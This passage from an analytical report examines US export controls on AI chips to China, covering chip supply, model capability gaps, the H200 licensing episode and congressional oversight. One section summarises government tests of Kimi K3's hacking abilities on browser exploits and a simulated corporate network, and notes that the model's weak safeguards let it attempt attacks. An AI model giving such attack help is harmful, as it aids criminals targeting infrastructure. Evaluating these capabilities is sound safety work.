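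The controls on chipmaking machines also explain only part of SMIC's low yields. TSMC began making 7-nanometer chips without EUV machines in 2018 and achieved good yields. But TSMC had years more experience, and it had unrestricted access to the best supporting machines and to their makers' engineers. SMIC has lacked such access since the United States put it on the Entity List in 2020. The ban on EUV matters more with each finer generation of chips, and TSMC switched to EUV for 5 nanometers. If SMIC expands at 5 nanometers without EUV, it will need more exposures per chip than TSMC ever used in mass production.

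Even so, SMIC is targeting half a million advanced wafers a month by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware, and Huawei is adding two factories of its own. If SMIC comes close to that target, the controls will have delayed China's production of AI chips by several years without stopping it. But output could stall long before then if lithography machines wear out faster than Chinese companies can replace them, as some experts on the servicing ban expect.

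### How much computing power does China have?

Nobody publishes a reliable total for China's AI computing power. Companies keep their computing power secret, and some of the chips Chinese companies use are smuggled or located in other countries. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China together hold about 90 percent of the computing power behind the leading models, but they don't give a separate figure for each country.

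Huawei's target for 2026 equals about 380,000 H100s. The median estimate of smuggled chips in 2024 adds 140,000, and the processors that Huawei reportedly obtained from TSMC add as many as 600,000, for a rough total of 1.1 million. This leaves out lawful purchases, rented chips and the output of smaller Chinese designers, so the true figure is probably higher, even if Huawei could not use all of the TSMC processors. By comparison, Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would gain access to as many as one million of Google's AI chips, the newest of which are more than twice as fast as an H100. That contract alone could provide about as much computing power as all the chips in the Chinese total.

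In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that the supply of advanced chips and memory is still the binding limit on Chinese AI. Some analysts expect China's electricity supply to make up the difference, since the country generates about twice as much power as the United States. Qian responds that cheap power helps a company run less efficient chips but can't replace chips, and that two-thirds of China's electricity goes to industry. Qian also notes that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, and that Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth of American salaries.

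The chip shortage has been easiest to see when Chinese companies try to serve customers. When Moonshot AI, a Beijing laboratory, released its Kimi K2 model in July 2025, users complained that it was very slow, and Moonshot publicly acknowledged the problem. According to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*, DeepSeek delayed a model around the same time to avoid similar trouble. The article also suggests that scarce chips help explain why Chinese companies publish their models' parameters. If a company can't serve its users, American or European firms can host the published model on their own chips.

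If that is right, the controls have had the unwelcome side effect of encouraging Chinese companies to release open-weight models, which no government can recall. The companies have other reasons to release them, such as winning over programmers abroad, so the controls are at most one cause among several.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Testers usually measure the gap between American and Chinese models in months. They find the American model that a new Chinese model can match and count the time between the two release dates. The result depends on which tests they use.

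Epoch AI, an American research institute, compares each country's best models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, uses its own tests, some of them private. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports CAISI's May 2026 findings on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the model that DeepSeek's rival Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released in June.

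Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment compared public tests with private ones, whose questions the models' developers cannot have seen. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports his results. Three other estimates concern particular models or skills. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compare open-weight models with closed ones only on hacking tasks. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that China has caught up.

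| Estimate by | Chinese models | Tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models, 2023 to 2025 | General ability | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, in The Decoder | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | 8 months |
| Ihle, in Hindustan Times | Models before GLM-5.2 | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| Ihle, in Hindustan Times | Models before GLM-5.2 | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
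| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Fedasiuk, in Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce | Kimi K3 | General ability | A couple of weeks |

The difference between Ihle's public and private test results matters most for interpreting the other estimates. Developers can, perhaps unintentionally, train their models on questions like those in public tests. He thinks Chinese laboratories do this more than American ones. If so, the low estimates understate the gap. CAISI's private tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro also suggest a larger gap. DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly equal to the leading American models of early 2026, but CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months older. However, CAISI is part of the American government,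 which has a stake in the result. Its claim that the gap is widening also conflicts with the testing company Artificial Analysis's index, which shows a fairly steady gap.

The gap looks much smaller when measured as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026 and called the gap "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts it at about 3 percent in October.

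A percentage is difficult to interpret without knowing how hard the test is. Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 81 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85 on tasks in a computer's command line. On long programming projects, GLM-5.2 scored 13 and Opus scored 26. An average over many easy tests will show a gap of a few percent even if the better model can do twice as much of the difficult work.

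Expectations about the gap between American and Chinese AI changed quickly in the second half of 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models in one ranking of front-end coding, which led to headlines such as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). By late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that export controls and a crackdown on copying American models' answers could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

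### The Kimi K3 hacking tests

The gap in hacking ability matters more for protecting infrastructure than the gap in general ability. The most detailed comparison is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the British and American testers published a week after Moonshot released the model.

ExploitBench tests models on 41 real flaws in the software that runs programs inside Google's Chrome browser. A model earns credit for each step from making the browser crash to taking control of it. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model. Kimi K3 never reached the last step, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's computer. The best American models reached it on an average of 20 flaws.

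The testers also ran the models on The Last Ones, the simulated company network described earlier.

| Result on The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks, out of 10 | Not reported | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The average step is better evidence than the number of complete attacks, because one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. Even so, a single success matters to a defender. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the network. A Chinese model did so three months later, though much less reliably.

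The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but customers get those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so a criminal might get more help from it than from an American model, even though it is weaker. The testers used only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 at the time.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the weak result may come from distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. A model trained this way on American models may learn little about hacking, because they usually refuse to write attack code. This is only a hypothesis. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's performance came from distillation, and in CAISI's tests GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind on hacking, a smaller gap than on general ability.

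AISI cautioned that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap did not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the large jump that the leading American models made in April. Barry's later estimate for GLM-5.3 suggests that the gap has not closed.

### What Moonshot expects to lose

BIS's November rule on remote access offers unusually direct evidence of how much computing power matters to a Chinese laboratory. Moonshot trains its models on rented chips and prefers foreign providers. It has released a major model every six months, in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the company expects 12 months or more between releases if it loses all foreign computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The same person said that computing capacity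 in China could not fill the gap, and that the next flagship, Kimi K4, might slip to around mid-2027.

A longer interval between releases widens the gap with American models, even if each new model is no further behind at release than the last. Suppose every Moonshot release matches American models from seven months earlier. With a release every six months, the company is 13 months behind just before the next model and 10 months behind on average. With a release once a year, it is 19 months behind just before the next model and 13 on average.

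The estimate comes from one anonymous source, and it describes a complete cutoff that hasn't happened. BIS can still grant licenses, and Moonshot is trying to rent more chips in Europe, where the American limit also applies. But The Information reported in November that Moonshot had already given up a $150 million deal for advanced Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data center.

Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on foreign data centers than other developers, which combine Nvidia chips with Chinese ones. Zhipu and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend chips. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether such systems can sustain long training runs. Comparing Moonshot with DeepSeek over the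 next year may show more about the value of rented chips than any estimate so far, although the two companies also differ in staff, money and methods.

### Why is the effect so hard to isolate?

Nobody can measure the effect of the controls directly, because that would require knowing how good Chinese models would be without them. American companies led before October 2022 and have more money and larger staffs, so some of the gap between American and Chinese models would exist without any controls. A narrowing gap doesn't prove that the controls failed either, since it might have closed altogether without them.

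Chips that Chinese companies already own delay the effect of the controls. DeepSeek trained V3, the model behind its sudden fame in January 2025, on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell in China until October 2023. Such chips work for years, so a ban on new ones only gradually reduces what a laboratory can do. Smuggled and rented chips also weaken the controls, and because both are hard to count, researchers can't say how much computing power went into a given Chinese model.

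Distillation adds another uncertainty, because it lets a Chinese company benefit from American computing power without using an American chip. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation by developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Generating the answers took little computing power. If each exchange had 2,000 tokens and the model had a trillion parameters, the total would be about 8 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of a training run of 10²⁵ operations. The Chinese developers save the expensive experimenting that taught the American model to give good answers.

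American companies got better at blocking distillation in the same months that BIS restricted rented chips, so the two effects overlap. Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. A person familiar with the project partly blamed safeguards against distillation and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation hurts sooner because it affects the later fine-tuning of a model, while losing rented chips affects the long initial training of a new flagship.

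That distinction may be weaker than it sounds. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that initial training will account for only 7 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing by late 2026, down from 67 percent in early 2024, while the later stages will account for 55 percent, up from about 5. If Chinese laboratories follow the same pattern, a chip shortage will hurt them at every stage.

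### Better algorithms shorten the delay

The largest complication is that researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. Ho and colleagues (2024) found a threefold annual fall from 2012 to 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, an American institute that studies AI risk, estimates a 16- to 60-fold annual fall. MIRI's estimate tracks whichever model was trained with the least computing at each level of ability, so it comes closest to what a laboratory experiences when it is catching up.

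These rates turn a shortage of computing power into a delay. A laboratory with half as much as its rival can match the rival's model once the amount required has halved:

delay in months = 12 × log(rival's computing power ÷ own) ÷ log(yearly fall in computing needed)

| Rival's advantage in computing power | 3-fold fall a year | 6-fold | 16-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 months | 5 | 3 | 2 |
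| 5 times | 18 months | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| 10 times | 25 months | 15 | 10 | 7 |

The calculation assumes that the lagging laboratory learns every new method as soon as its rival does, which is too favorable to the laggard. It still shows why the effect of the controls is so hard to see. If the controls had halved the computing power that Chinese laboratories use for training, the setback would have been two to eight months, and testers' estimates of the present gap differ by more than that.

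A model's ability depends only loosely on the computing power used to train it. Epoch AI estimates that Elon Musk's company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Moonshot used about 4 × 10²⁴, less than a hundredth as many, to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released four months later. The two models scored 147 and 145 on Epoch's index, a difference within the margin of error. Epoch labels its figure for Grok 4 speculative, but only a very large error would change this conclusion.

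A chip shortage slows research even if, as a critic of the controls could conclude, China already has enough chips to match the best models. According to Qian, researchers at Chinese laboratories are less free to try new ideas because computing power is scarce. Laboratories find better algorithms by running many experiments, and each experiment needs chips. A laboratory short of chips can copy published methods but will discover fewer of its own, and it depends on its rivals to keep publishing. The controls may therefore do more to stop China from taking the lead than to stop it from following.

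### Have the controls sped up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Critics argue that the controls gave China a reason to make the chips it used to buy. Until recently, Chinese cloud companies preferred Nvidia's chips, which were faster and came with software that their engineers already knew. Once the best chips became unavailable, those companies had to buy from Huawei. Huawei gained revenue and customers who found faults in its products and wrote software for them.

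DeepSeek V4 is the clearest example. DeepSeek optimized the model for Huawei's Ascend chips and software and gave Huawei early access that it denied to Nvidia and AMD. Alibaba and Tencent offered it as a service within hours of its release in April 2026. Every large Chinese model that runs well on Ascend makes it easier for the next company to do without Nvidia, whose software was once the hardest part of its business to replace. Chan expects the performance gap with American models to widen in the near term but thinks the move to Ascend could make China's AI industry less vulnerable to foreign supply restrictions over time.

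Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency long before 2022. The Chinese government set up a national chip investment fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014. Its *Made in China 2025* plan, published in 2015, set a target for domestic suppliers to provide 70 percent of core components and materials by 2025. Huawei introduced its first Ascend chips in 2018. On this view, China would have replaced Nvidia as soon as it could, and selling it more chips in the meantime would only have helped its AI companies.

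The reply is right about the government's intentions, but it doesn't show what Chinese companies would have done without the controls. Alibaba and ByteDance kept buying Nvidia chips for years after the 2015 plan, and Huawei's first Ascend chips had few large customers outside the state sector. The government also increased its spending after the controls began. In 2024 it set up a third round of the chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about as much as the first two rounds together. Some of that increase might have come anyway, and part of the earlier effort was a response to American pressure, since the United States had cut off the Chinese telecom company ZTE in 2018 and begun restricting Huawei in 2019.

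Banning chip sales to China also increases demand for Chinese chips, while banning sales of chipmaking machines limits how many chips Chinese factories can make. Huawei's rising prices are consistent with both effects, as buyers with no alternative compete for too few chips. Critics are therefore probably right that the controls brought forward the switch to Chinese chips, and defenders are right that China has less computing power for now.

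Whether the controls were worthwhile depends on when computing power matters most. If the next few years decide which country has the leading AI, a Chinese chip shortage now may be worth having a more independent Chinese industry in the 2030s. If progress continues for decades, the United States will have gained a temporary lead but lost the ability to cut off supply, which its current controls depend on.

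## Is it safer to sell China weaker American chips or none?

American chip controls leave China short of computing power for now, but they also send Chinese customers to Huawei. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the United States could avoid helping Huawei by letting Nvidia sell China good chips, though not its best ones. The Trump administration has tried this twice, with the H20 in 2025 and the much faster H200 in 2026. Each time, Chinese officials kept out most of the chips that American officials had approved.

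### The case for each side

The argument for selling has four premises:

1. Chinese companies that can buy good Nvidia chips will keep writing their software for them, and so stay dependent on an American product.
2. A company that buys from Nvidia does not buy from Huawei, which then has less money to improve its own chips.
3. Nvidia's profits in China pay for research that keeps American chips ahead.
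4. The chips on sale are weak enough that these gains outweigh the harm from China's extra computing power.

Huang made this case again in testimony to Congress in December 2026. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) quotes his earlier complaint that "shielding Chinese chipmakers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad". Louis-Vincent Gave, head of the financial firm Gavekal, compares the strategy to a drug dealer's, since Nvidia wants to "hook" China and then have power over it.

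Opponents of selling argue from three premises of their own:

1. Computing power is what Chinese laboratories lack most, so every chip lets them do more.
2. Nobody can reliably keep chips sold to civilian companies away from China's military.
3. The Chinese government will drop foreign chips as soon as it can, however many it buys in the meantime.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies mainly on the last of these. He wrote in January 2026 that China will take many years to build its own chip industry, and that selling it chips only gives it "a big boost during that time". Both men have a commercial interest in the answer, because Nvidia would earn money from selling chips in China and Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories.

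The two sides mainly disagree about how Chinese buyers and officials would behave. If Beijing let companies choose their own chips, many would stay with Nvidia and Huang's plan could work. If Beijing made them switch to Huawei, American sales would only fill the gap until Huawei could make enough chips.

### The H20 in 2025

The H20, which Nvidia designed to fit under the October 2023 limits, calculates about a seventh as fast as the H100 but reads its memory about a fifth faster. That makes it poor for training a model but good for running one, where memory speed often matters more.

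In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. In July the administration reversed the decision, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

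On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained "backdoors", meaning hidden ways for an outsider to control the chip or extract data. Nvidia denied that it did. Over the following weeks, Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In the quarter that ended in October, Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s.

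### What the United States allowed in January 2026

Huang met President Trump in early December 2025, while officials were debating whether to allow H200 sales to China. Huang said "We have no clue" when asked whether China would accept the chip, according to the Taipei Times (2025). On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. Members of both parties objected, and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned that China would copy the technology and mass-produce it, according to The National's *Nvidia and Trump criticised after China H200 announcement* (2025).

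The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the trillion-parameter model in the earlier examples fits in a single eight-chip server. Nvidia has two newer, faster generations of chips, and the administration never agreed to its request to sell one of them, Blackwell, to China.

The rule that BIS published on 15 January 2026 replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory that moves less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X scores 20,919, so BIS apparently drew the line just above it. Exporters must also meet these conditions:

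- **Already on sale:** American customers could buy the chip when BIS published the rule. Nvidia therefore cannot use this policy for a new chip designed for China.
- **Volume:** Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- **Supply:** Chinese orders may not delay American ones or take factory capacity from them.
- **Testing:** An independent American laboratory must test each shipment in the United States. It may test a sample.
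- **Users:** The buyer must screen everyone who uses the chips, including over a network, and the exporter must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

The testing condition also helps the government collect the 25 percent fee that Trump had announced. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips must enter the United States for testing, and the government can charge an import tariff on them. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the United States raised tariffs on chips with the same performance thresholds in parallel with the rule. On a $25,000 chip, a 25 percent tariff is $6,250.

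One odd result is that BIS still presumes it will refuse an H200 to a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia but may approve the same chip for the same company in Shenzhen, where American officials have far less chance of inspecting it.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, justified the policy in the agency's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) by saying that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

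### Why so few chips arrived

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the government's license figures, which give the numbers companies requested and BIS approved (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). The figures for what happened to the chips come from anonymous sources in a Reuters report, which CNA carried the same month as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

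| | AI chips |
|---|---|
| Companies asked to sell to China, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| BIS approved in those months | 879,000 |
| In storage in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| Chinese officials were prepared to let in, as of July | Fewer than 200,000 |
| Several large Chinese internet companies had each received | About 10,000 |

The approved chips would have raised Chinese computing power about 80 percent above the earlier rough total of 1.1 million H100 equivalents. To ship them all within the volume cap, Nvidia and AMD would need to have shipped at least 1.76 million of the same chips to American customers.

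Deliveries took much longer. By May about ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, had American permission to buy the chips but had received none, according to *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (Outlook India). In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The Chinese government began allowing limited deliveries under its own import licenses around August. Even then, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), companies had to keep most of their American allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland.

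On 17 November Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. Financial Express points out that this covers all licensed Hopper-generation chips, a group that includes the H200. The amount is hard to reconcile with the Hong Kong stockpile, since 600,000 chips would be worth $12 billion even at $20,000 each. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales, or the stockpile is smaller than Reuters' sources believe.

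Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced at the same time that the company was "no longer shipping" these products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Huang had resigned days earlier over reports of affairs, including one with a woman whom some American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Nvidia may have stopped shipping because of the political pressure, or because the chips already waiting in Hong Kong gave it little reason to send more.

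Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, but the halt appears to have outlasted his return, since The Korea Times described it on 3 December without mentioning a restart. Nvidia became more cautious within days of his return, reportedly stopping server makers such as Dell from shipping to customers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia's board has also set up a committee on national security and export controls.

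### Why China limits American chips

Chinese officials justify their limits much as Western governments justify excluding Huawei. When the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia in 2025, the regulator cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips, and American experts who had said that tracking and remote shutdown were technically ready. It published no evidence that the H20 contained either feature.

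China had already applied this reasoning to critical infrastructure. In May 2023 the same regulator announced that products from the American memory maker Micron had failed a security review, and it told operators of critical information infrastructure to stop buying them. It did not describe the flaws. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the government had told data centers with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide case by case on projects further along.

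An AI chip's maker supplies the software that controls the chip and often updates that software. As with Huawei, the maker could misuse those updates, and its government could order it to. But a data center can keep its AI servers off the public internet and test updates before installing them. A hidden feature in an Nvidia chip would also affect Nvidia's customers in every country, which gives the company a strong reason not to add one.

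China's fear of losing its supply has a much firmer basis. The United States stopped sales of the H20 without warning in April 2025, and seven months after BIS began accepting H200 applications on easier terms, the first chips had barely arrived. In November Nvidia stopped shipping altogether. A Chinese company that planned a data center around American chips would have had to change those plans several times in two years. This is a good reason not to rely on future deliveries, but it doesn't justify removing chips that already work, because a halt in sales does not switch them off.

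The Chinese limits also protect Chinese chipmakers, just as American exemptions from the FCC's equipment bans reward companies that move factories to the United States. Outsiders can't tell how much weight Chinese officials gave to security. The Information reported in July that they wanted companies to use the H200 for training and Chinese processors for running models. Officials who mainly feared spying would have had little reason to accept foreign chips for training, which exposes a company's data and its unfinished model. That division makes more sense as industrial policy, since training is what Huawei's chips do worst.

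### Did selling create dependence?

Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips. By the end of October 2026, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, or about $112,000 per chip. That was roughly three times the price a year earlier. Companies would not pay such prices if Huawei's products worked equally well for them.

Their preference has not produced the dependence Huang predicted, because the Chinese government overrides it. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser and a supporter of chip sales, said early on that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). In August 2026, Nvidia told investors that the Chinese government had restricted sales of some licensed H200 products.

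Huang could plausibly answer that the test was unfair. Before 2022, Nvidia's Chinese customers had shown little interest in leaving. American controls then gave Chinese officials the argument they needed to push companies toward Huawei, and a few months of conditional sales could not undo that. But the United States can no longer return to its earlier policy simply by issuing licenses, because Chinese officials now expect it to withdraw them.

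Selling chips to keep China dependent gives the United States power only if it might cut off supply, and each cutoff gives Chinese companies more reason to find another supplier. Selling reliably for many years might keep them dependent on Nvidia, but American officials could not then use that dependence to put pressure on China.

### Would sales hurt Huawei and help American research?

The claim about Huawei depends on whether Huawei can make enough chips to meet demand. In 2026 it could not, as its rising prices showed. If 10 buyers each want one chip, and Huawei has 6 to sell and Nvidia sells 4, Huawei still sells all 6. It would probably have to charge less and so lose some revenue, but China would have 10 chips instead of 6.

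The 600,000 H200s stockpiled in Hong Kong have more than one and a half times the combined TPP of the 950PR chips that Huawei hopes to make in 2026. Releasing the H200s at once could push prices down sharply and make some of Huawei's customers reconsider. Chinese officials presumably know this, which may be one reason they have not released them.

If Huawei and SMIC meet their expansion plans, Huawei could have chips to spare in a few years, and an Nvidia sale would then be more likely to take a customer from Huawei. That would strengthen the commercial argument for selling, but the Chinese government would have even less need to allow the purchases.

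The claim about research funding is weak at present because Nvidia does not lack money for research. Financial Express reports that Nvidia made a profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the October quarter, so the licensed sales to China made up about 2 percent of revenue. Even winning the whole $50 billion annual market that Huang has described would add only about a tenth to Nvidia's annual revenue at the current rate. Sales to China would matter more to a smaller American company such as AMD, or to Nvidia if demand elsewhere fell.

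### Did denial's premises hold up?

The premise that computing power is scarce in China is the best supported, given the grey-market prices and the 3.4 million chips that companies asked to sell there. Ten thousand H200s running at a fifth to a third of their top speed could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in one to two months. But the Chinese government turned down computing power that its companies badly wanted. It evidently puts some value on independence even if that slows its progress in AI, which opponents of chip sales tend to overlook when they describe each license as a gain for China.

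The third premise has also held, and earlier than Amodei expected. Chinese officials restricted foreign chips well before domestic factories could replace them, so the sales gave China a much smaller boost than he feared. Licenses are still risky even if Chinese officials block most of the chips, because they could change their minds in a day and let 600,000 chips across the border from Hong Kong.

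The military premise is harder to test, because nobody outside the companies and the Chinese government knows how the delivered chips are being used. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports approvals for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to China's military:

| Buyer | AI chips approved |
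|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |

Together they account for 31 percent of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called the share "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had carried out any serious security review. The department answered that the January rule adds significant security requirements. Being on the Pentagon's list doesn't mean a company will give its chips to the army, and Tencent has called its listing a mistake. But the buyer does the screening, so if the Chinese government ordered Alibaba to run a military program on its H200s, American officials would probably not find out.

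Selling H200s to China or withholding them makes little difference to hackers who target power grids or telecom networks. One eight-chip server could complete an attack like the one on the Zero Energy test network in about 25 hours, and hackers could get a server under either policy, on the grey market if necessary.

A complete ban is not an option, because China can still buy chips that fall below the American limits. According to CNA, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion, or about $11,700 each. The card is less powerful than the H200. In September 2025 Chinese regulators reportedly told companies to stop buying a similar card, the RTX Pro 6000D, so these orders may not all be delivered. If they are, they will bring Nvidia far more money than the H200 has, and perhaps bring China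 more computing power.

### How soon does the extra computing power matter?

Analysts at the Brookings Institution argue that the answer depends on how soon far more capable AI arrives. Suppose selling chips gives Chinese laboratories 30 percent more computing power for five years but leaves China's own chip production 30 percent lower for the ten years after that. Selling would then be a mistake if AI that transforms military and economic power arrives in year three, but the better choice if it arrives in year ten.

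Since nobody can be sure of the date, a government could hedge by selling only chips that are several generations old. This would limit the near-term boost to China, but it would also make the chips less attractive to buyers who have a domestic alternative.

The H200 episode weakens the case for selling, even for people who expect slow progress. Their case depends on American sales holding back Chinese chipmakers, but the Chinese government has shown that it will reserve much of the market for those chipmakers whatever the United States allows. If it keeps doing so, selling will give Chinese laboratories a near-term boost while delaying Huawei very little. The case for selling would regain strength if the Chinese government relaxed its limits on American chips, for example because SMIC's output stalled and Chinese companies fell far behind.

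### Should Congress review the sales?

The president and BIS made the H200 decision without a vote in Congress, and some members want a formal say. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which Mast introduced in December 2025, would treat advanced AI chips somewhat like weapons by requiring the Commerce Department to notify Congress before licensing their sale to China or another adversary. Congress would then have 30 days to block the sale by joint resolution. Mast's committee approved the bill by a large majority in January 2026, but it has not become law.

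Congress has had a similar power over arms sales for decades, but it has never stopped one with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The bill's advance notice may be more useful than the vote. BIS had approved 879,000 chips by the end of May, but the public learned the total only in November, when Mast used his existing power to release license data. Under the bill, members would have seen each large license beforehand and could have questioned officials about Tencent's 150,000 chips while the sale was still pending.

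Supporters of sales object that a month's delay for each license would make American suppliers even less dependable. A customer in Shenzhen already waits for approval from two governments, and every notice would become a political fight.

Lawmakers have also tried to put American buyers first through the GAIN AI Act, which would have made sales to China harder by requiring chipmakers to serve American customers before Chinese ones. In December 2025 Huang met members of the Senate Banking Committee and pushed them to drop it, according to The National (2025). Congress left the act out of that year's defense bill, but a month later BIS adopted a similar idea in its conditions on American supply. BIS can drop those conditions at any time, whereas only Congress could have repealed the act.

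The mood in Congress has hardened since. At Huang's Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said of advanced chips going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit and asked why the government had let him do it.

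## What do the controls cost, and can they leave infrastructure less secure?

Stricter controls also cost more. Chip and equipment makers lose sales, and China has responded to several American measures by withholding minerals. Most of these losses are commercial, but some fall on the people who build and defend critical systems. In June 2026, the US government used export control law against AI models that organizations in allied countries were using to find flaws in their own software.

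### Lost sales and research money

One forecast is that BIS's November rule on rented chips will cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion. If the whole loss came in one year, it would equal about 10 to 13 percent of Nvidia's annual revenue at the October quarter's rate.

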